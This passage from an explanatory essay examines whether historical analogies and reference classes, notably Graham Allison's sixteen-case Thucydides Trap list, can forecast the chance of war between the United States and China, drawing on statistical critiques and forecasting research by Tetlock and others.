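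Westad told the Stimson Center that he rejects the comparison with the Cold War because today's world has several great powers instead of two, they all belong to one market economy, and ideology determines much less of what they do. Even in the best years of détente, the Soviet Union accounted for only about 1 percent of American goods trade, a small fraction of China's share today.

Khong criticised the Cold War analogy in a 2022 article, "How Not to Learn from History". It builds on his studies of Vietnam, in which officials made four mistakes:

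1. They settled on one of the first cases that came to mind.
2. They chose it because it resembled the present on the surface.
3. They neglected the differences.
4. They kept the analogy after evidence had turned against it.

The Cold War is an obvious analogy for the rivalry between the United States and China. It is the most recent great-power rivalry that Americans remember, and it also set the United States against a nuclear-armed state under a communist party. The American victory makes the analogy more tempting, since predicting success is one of the six tasks that Khong says analogies perform. But when the Soviet Union lost, its economy was stagnant and much smaller than the American one, and it had national republics that wanted to leave. China's economy is far larger relative to America's, and more than nine in ten of its people belong to one ethnic group.

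Chinese leaders also know how the Cold War ended. E-International Relations reports that China has long wanted to learn from the Soviet Union's mistakes, so a strategy that depends on Beijing repeating them may not succeed. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* observes that much of the debate consists of finding similarities and differences. Some differences are to be expected, and the ones that matter to an official are those that affect whether containment would work again.

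Supporters of containment can also easily miss what the end of the Cold War teaches about judging intentions. Yarhi-Milo found that by mid-1988 Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their minds about Soviet aims, partly because of Gorbachev's actions and partly because they had met him. American intelligence agencies, which relied mainly on counts of Soviet weapons, did not change their estimates until mid-1989. Reagan judged Gorbachev well from personal impressions, but Chamberlain used the same method and misjudged Hitler.

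## Is a set of past cases a safer guide than a single analogy?

One past case can show that a rivalry may end in war, but not how often rivalries do. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a group of comparable past cases (a reference class) and the share of them that ended in a given way (the base rate). Graham Allison made the best-known attempt to supply both for the United States and China. He listed 16 rivalries between a rising and a ruling power since 1500 and counted 12 that ended in war.

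### Allison's sixteen rivalries

In a 1980 lecture at the US Naval War College, the novelist Herman Wouk likened the Cold War to the rivalry of Athens and Sparta and spoke of a "Thucydidean trap." Allison applied the phrase to China some thirty years later. In his account, a rising power grows more confident and demands more say, while the ruling power becomes fearful and tries to keep things as they are. Under that strain, a crisis that governments would normally contain, such as the murder of an archduke, can lead to a war that none of them wanted. The evidence is in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which Allison also used in his 2017 book *Destined for War*.

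| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| Early 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | Hapsburg-Valois wars |
| 16th–17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Ottoman-Hapsburg wars |
| Early 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Thirty Years' War |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Anglo-Dutch wars |
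| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | Series of wars |
| Around 1800 | Britain | France | Napoleonic wars |
| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Crimean War |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Franco-Prussian War |
| Around 1900 | China and Russia | Japan | Sino-Japanese and Russo-Japanese wars |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | Britain | Germany | First World War |
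| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Second World War in Europe |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Second World War in the Pacific |
| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s onwards | Britain and France | Germany | No war |

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team read broad histories by writers such as William Langer, A. J. P. Taylor and Paul Kennedy, and noted every rivalry these historians described as one between a major rising power and a major ruling one. They compared the descriptions with leading accounts of each case and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle serious disagreements. They counted a case as a war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people a year, the threshold used by the Correlates of War project, which keeps a standard list of modern wars. The team set no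 threshold for how fast or how far a power had to rise, because scholars have no agreed measure of national power.

In a 2015 article for The Atlantic, also available as the Belfer Center's *The Thucydides Trap*, Allison used the list to forecast that war between the United States and China in the coming decades was "more likely than not". He added that war was not inevitable, since four of the rivalries had ended without one, though only after painful adjustments on both sides. These statements are consistent, because a 75 percent chance of war leaves a 25 percent chance of avoiding it. The forecast can be no more reliable than the count it is based on.

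### Xi Jinping's use of the phrase

Harvard Kennedy School reports that Allison visits China every quarter and has discussed with Xi Jinping and his senior staff how to escape the Thucydides Trap. In Seattle in September 2015, Xi said that no such trap existed, but that great powers could create one for themselves by repeatedly miscalculating.

In 2026, Xi Jinping no longer denied the Thucydides Trap. At talks in Beijing on 14 May, he asked Donald Trump whether their countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap and create a new paradigm of major-country relations", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, he said that "the Thucydides Trap can be overcome". In *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, Wang (2026) calls this perhaps the simplest and most consequential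 sentence of the visit, and interprets it as an offer under which neither country would treat the other's success as a threat to its existence.

Others heard the phrase as an insult. *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face* (Hilden, 2026) quotes Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies, who took it to mean that the United States is in decline and China is replacing it. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, agreed, and found it odd that Trump let the remark pass. *Trump, Xi urge pursuit of common ground as they meet* (Garekar, 2026) says Trump had reportedly reacted vehemently in private after the May meeting. Yun Sun, who directs the Stimson Center's China programme, told Garekar that by using the phrase China accepts that it is a rising power threatening the existing one. She thinks Xi's message is that the two should manage the competition.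 CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the May question as an effort to make the relationship more stable.

The phrase can carry all these meanings because Allison blames the danger on both the rising power's demands and the ruling power's fear. An American can use it to ask China to demand less, while a Chinese leader can use it to ask the United States to be less afraid. Garekar's definition emphasizes the ruling power's part, since she describes a war that breaks out when an established power tries to constrain a rising one. Xi's remarks are therefore poor evidence of how likely he thinks a war is, and he could use the phrase in the same way without having seen the list of 16 cases.

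### How much can 12 out of 16 show?

If the 16 rivalries were a random sample from a much larger number of similar ones, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of war would run from about 51 to 90 percent. This is roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the sample reasonably well. At the lower end, war would be only slightly more likely than peace. A fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 16 tosses about 4 percent of the time. If historians reclassified one of the 12 wars as peace, the comparable figure for at least 11 heads would be about 10 percent, and the usual test would no longer rule out an even chance of war.

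Allison's team tried to collect every case since 1500 rather than draw a random sample, and argues that a complete set avoids the usual problems of selection bias. That is a good answer if the aim is only to describe the past. But anyone who applies the 75 percent figure to China is using the 16 cases to predict a seventeenth, so the uncertainty of a small sample still applies.

The cases are also not independent. The Hapsburgs appear in three consecutive rows, and the Belfer Center's summaries show that two of these wars were connected. After Charles V's army captured Francis I of France in 1525, Francis sought help from the Ottoman sultan Suleiman, who attacked Hungary the next year and besieged Vienna in 1529. Germany's and Japan's wars of the 1940s merged into the Second World War, which grew partly out of the First. Counting the three Hapsburg rivalries as one case and the three rivalries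 behind the two world wars as another would leave 12 cases, 8 of which ended in war, and would widen the interval to between 39 and 86 percent.

The 75 percent figure also lacks a time limit. The Ottoman-Hapsburg wars on the list began in 1526 and ended in 1699, while the English and Dutch fought all their wars on the list within about twenty years. A 75 percent chance of war spread evenly over 50 years is about 2.7 percent a year, and over 20 years it is about 6.7 percent a year. Governments would plan differently for those two risks.

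Readers may also imagine a bigger war than the count requires, since a naval battle that killed 1,000 people would qualify just as a nuclear war would. Chinese and American troops killed far more than 1,000 of each other's soldiers in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but China was then too weak to count as a rising power threatening to displace the United States.

### Who was rising, and did the rise cause the war?

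Critics have also gone through the list case by case, starting with the war that gave the trap its name. Freedman (2017), in *Destined for War*, a review of Allison's book, points out that Athenian power had not been growing much before the Peloponnesian War, and suggests that Athens mismanaged its alliances instead. Allison's favourite sentence from Thucydides says that the rise of Athens and Sparta's fear "made war inevitable", but in other translations fear forces the Spartans to fight. In Thucydides' narrative, the Spartans debated whether to fight, their king Archidamus urged them to wait and prepare, and the assembly voted that Athens had broken the peace. Platias and Trigkas, in *Unravelling the Thucydides’ Trap*, argue that the war was a deliberate choice rather than an accidental escalation. If so, it is a poor model for the wars Allison warns about, which nobody would have chosen.

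Allison's list includes the First World War as a contest between Britain and Germany. Freedman objects that their naval race was over before July 1914 and that the war came from a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which Germany and Russia handled badly. He allows that German fear of Russia's growing power may have played a part. That would still be a case of one power fearing another's rise, but the pair would be Germany and Russia. Allison could keep the case by changing the pair, but he would then have to explain why a theory that led him to the wrong rivals in 1914 should lead him to the right ones now, when China also has to reckon with India and Japan.

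In several of the wars, the rising power attacked first. Sweden invaded northern Germany in 1630, and Japan attacked Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941. Allison's theory allows for this, because the ruling power's efforts to contain a rival can provoke the rival to strike. According to the case summaries, the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus was alarmed by a Hapsburg plan to build a fleet in the Baltic, which the Hapsburg general considered defensive. In 2021, Hal Brands and the American political scientist Michael Beckley offered another explanation. They argue that a power that is still catching up has every reason to wait, and that it becomes dangerous when its growth slows and it expects to fall behind. They count the Russo-Japanese War, the First World War and the Pacific War as examples. By their account, a slowdown in China's growth would be a warning sign, whereas many readers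 of Allison would expect it to reduce the danger.

The peaceful cases are also hard to apply today. The Case File gives reasons why Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands by treaty in 1494 instead of fighting. Neither could easily afford a war, and both remembered an expensive stalemate in the 1470s. Above all, the pope could threaten to excommunicate either king, which would have undermined his right to rule. The first two reasons have parallels today, but no authority has comparable power over both Washington and Beijing.

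### What the list leaves out

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, argues that nobody can say which cases belong on Allison's list, because Allison never defines "rise", "rule" or "threaten to displace". His main example is Germany's recent rise past Britain and France, which Allison lists as a peaceful case although all three countries were allies. Hanania asks why, if that counts, the American replacement of France in Indochina after 1954 does not. Joseph Nye similarly complained in 2017 that it is unclear what counts as a case.

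Since the 1990s China's economy has overtaken those of Russia, Britain, France and Japan, and China has fought none of them over it. The rule that admits Germany as a case would also admit these four, which would bring the total to 12 wars in 20 cases, or 60 percent. Hanania did a larger recount using the 14 additional cases that Allison's project was considering, seven of which ended in war.

| Coding | Wars | Cases | Rate | 95% interval |
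|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's list | 12 | 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| Overlapping wars merged | 8 | 12 | 67% | 39–86% |
| The 14 candidate cases added | 19 | 30 | 63% | 46–78% |
| China's four peaceful overtakings added | 12 | 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Allison's list and the candidates, only since about 1950 | 1 | 7 | 14% | 3–51% |

The first four rows differ less than the argument about them might suggest. Cases from all five centuries give a rate of war somewhat above one half, with a wide interval. The large change comes from dropping every case before 1950, on the grounds that nuclear weapons, satellites that let governments count each other's forces, and the end of colonial conquest may have changed how rivalries end. Seven cases cannot prove this, since the interval still includes, though barely, an even chance of war.

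Hanania's other objection, selection bias, would apply even to a perfect list. Allison's cases are rivalries that historians had already identified, and historians are more likely to notice the ones that led to war. Hanania compares this with finding the most aggressive men in a bar, recording how often they fight, and using that to predict whether two strong men chosen at random will fight. Japan's economy grew enormously after 1950 without any military challenge to the United States, so its postwar rise is not among Allison's cases. Such a list omits countries that chose not to become rivals, although governments would want to learn from that choice. The political scientist Steve Chan also raises selection bias, along with measurement problems and vague causal mechanisms, in *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*.

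An appendix to Allison's book lists seven "straw men", one of which is that 16 cases are too few to support a law. He replies, "Agreed", and says that he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not to create a data set for statisticians. Hanania finds this inconsistent with Allison's forecast of "more likely than not", a statistical conclusion from the same 16 cases, and notes that Allison briefed National Security Council staff on the trap in 2017. The complaint is fair, but if Allison gives up the forecast, the cases can still suggest how rivals blunder into wars and how some avoided them, whether the rate is 60 or 75 percent.

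McKinney (2017), in *Straw Men and the Thucydides Trap*, defended Allison against a review by the historian Arthur Waldron, who had called Allison's book superficial and accused him of misreading Thucydides. McKinney considered the review itself superficial.

Freedman thinks very little of the book would have to change if the trap were removed, because the risks over Taiwan, Korea and the South China Sea would remain. He recalls that in 2004 Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade to be "more likely than not", the phrase he later used about China. No attack came. One miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave odds only slightly better than even, but Freedman's point is about the method of painting a bleak picture to persuade readers to adopt the remedies.

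### One rivalry, several reference classes

Even a better list of power transitions would leave open the deeper question of which set of cases to use, because the rivalry between the United States and China is also a relationship between two nuclear-armed states and between two large trading partners. The logician John Venn noticed in 1866 that any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes, each with its own statistics. Philosophers now call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem.

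The commonly used version of the Correlates of War list ends in 2007, when nine states had nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs. Only one pair had fought a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths while both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought that war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. There is no standard base rate of war between large trading partners, because researchers usually measure trade as a quantity and do not sort countries into partners and non-partners.

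| Class containing the United States and China | Cases | Wars | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising against ruling power since 1500 | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Rising against ruling power since about 1950 | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Pairs of nuclear-armed states, up to 2007 | 36 | 1 | 3% |
| Large trading partners: pairs among Britain, France, Germany and Russia in 1914 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Large trading partners: the United States and its ten largest partners of 2000, up to 2026 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

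China belongs to the last class, and the 1914 pairs represent a class of close trading partners that fear one another. The rates run from 0 to 75 percent, and although each count is correct, they cannot all be the chance that the United States and China will fight. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap* quotes the philosopher Jenann Ismael to explain why. A general probability applies to a class of events and is conditional on membership of that class, while a single-case probability applies to one particular event. Going from "12 of 16 such rivalries ended in war" to "this one has a 75 percent chance" assumes that nothing else known about this rivalry matters.

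The nuclear figure is also flawed, because most of the 36 pairs, such as Britain and France, had no reason to fight whatever weapons they owned. Someone could count only the hostile pairs, for example the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, China with Russia and India, and India with Pakistan. The rate would rise to one in six, but whoever chose the pairs would have to decide what counts as hostile, much as Allison's team had to decide what counts as rising. Researchers who tried to isolate the effect of the weapons disagree. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that pairs of nuclear states were much less likely to go to war than other pairs. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the evidence and found no reliable difference.

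Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Power transitions between nuclear-armed states would be a narrower class than any in the table. It includes the United States and the Soviet Union, and perhaps Russia and China, and neither case led to war. Zero wars in two cases is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 0 to about 66 percent, so the class is too small for reliable statistics. A broader class has more cases, but it includes less similar ones, such as the 1494 treaty and the Anglo-Dutch wars.

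Choosing a class of cases therefore means choosing a level of generality, as describing the July ultimatum did. Describing 1914 as "rising power threatens ruling power" leaves out the Balkans, the railway timetables and the absence of nuclear weapons. The table of 16 cases makes this choice harder to see, because a percentage looks more objective than a comparison with the Kaiser.

A set of cases still has an advantage over a single analogy. It has to include peaceful rivalries, so anyone using it has to say how often the feature occurs without a war, as they would with a likelihood ratio. A critic can then add or remove a case and show how the answer changes.

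### Do forecasters do better with several cases?

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested a structured way to forecast from several analogies in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute with nurses, a hostile company takeover and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over river water. For each conflict, the experts chose from a short list of possible decisions. In the structured procedure, they first listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was, and matched each case's outcome to one of the listed decisions. The researchers, rather than the experts, then made the forecast by taking the outcome of the highest-rated case.

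| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more cases and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |
| Role-playing by students | 62% |

Experts who simply gave their opinion did barely better than chance, but listing analogies helped considerably. The 60 percent figure is less secure, because people who know several close cases firsthand probably know more about such conflicts in general. The last row comes from Green's earlier work on the same conflicts, in which students acted out the parties' roles and the researchers used the outcome of their negotiation as the forecast. This result suggests that working through how each side will respond can be as useful as looking at the past.

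The structured procedure would not produce Allison's 75 percent for China, because he weighted every rivalry equally. An expert who rated the Cold War the closest of the 16 cases would forecast no war, and one who rated Britain and Germany closest would forecast war. In Green and Armstrong's experiment, the experts' ratings were good enough to beat chance, but they were rating labour disputes and takeovers, which have many known outcomes.

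From the mid-1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 27,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as more of something, less of it, or no change. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that the experts did about as well as someone who gave each future the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated recent trends. About 15 percent of the outcomes they called impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the outcomes they called certain did not.

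Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things, a distinction he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes, who drew on several ideas and changed their minds more easily, were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields. Someone who explains every quarrel between Washington and Beijing by the rise of China resembles a hedgehog, and so does someone who explains them all by analogy with 1914.

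Later research suggests that people can learn to do better. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to receive training. The training took less than an hour and included advice to look for reference classes (which the project called comparison classes). Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened.

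Chang and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from comparison classes, because the training also covered other habits, such as averaging several estimates and reviewing past mistakes. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues later analysed forecasters' written reasons and found that the most accurate forecasters referred to comparison classes more often and were more likely to weigh arguments on both sides. This is a correlation, and good forecasters may be more inclined to write such things. Together, the two studies still make a reasonable case for the outside view, in which a forecaster starts from how often such things happen and only then adjusts for what is special about the present case.

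Starting from one reference class is risky when the rates differ as widely between classes as they do for China. A forecaster could list the rates for several classes, weigh them by relevance, and choose a figure between them. The result depends on judgement, but the range of rates shows how much. Two forecasters who started at 3 percent and 75 percent would at least know that they disagreed about whether nuclear weapons had changed how great powers behave.

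### Events as rare as a great-power war

The tournaments provide little evidence about whether these methods can predict a great-power war. Most of their questions had answers within a year, and Tetlock reported that accuracy in his earlier study fell towards chance about five years out. Allison's forecast concerns decades. Tetlock and three colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Some slow developments may therefore be predictable over long periods, but the study doesn't show that great-power wars are.

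The main obstacle is a lack of feedback. Forecasters improve by learning which of their predictions failed, but great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. The 73 years since then are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if there were the same chance of a great-power war every year, and that chance were about 4 percent, a run of peace this long would happen about one time in twenty. At that rate, the chance of such a war within the next twenty years would be about 56 percent, compared with about 4 percent if the annual chance were 0.2 percent. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, examined the record of wars since 1823 and concluded in 2018 that the present peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from a lucky run.

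Good forecasters also disagree about such events even after long discussion. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments and 80 specialists spent months trying to persuade one another about catastrophic risks. The typical forecaster in the first group gave about a 4 percent chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the typical nuclear specialist gave about 8 percent.

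One way around the problem is to split the chance of a war between the United States and China into two parts, roughly the chance of a serious crisis multiplied by the chance that the crisis escalates. Crises, such as the clashes over the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s and in 1995–96 and the 2001 collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter, are common enough to forecast and score. Forecasters could find out within a year or two how well they predict them. To estimate the chance of escalation, they have only a few crises, none of which became a war, so they also have to draw on an account of how a crisis spreads.
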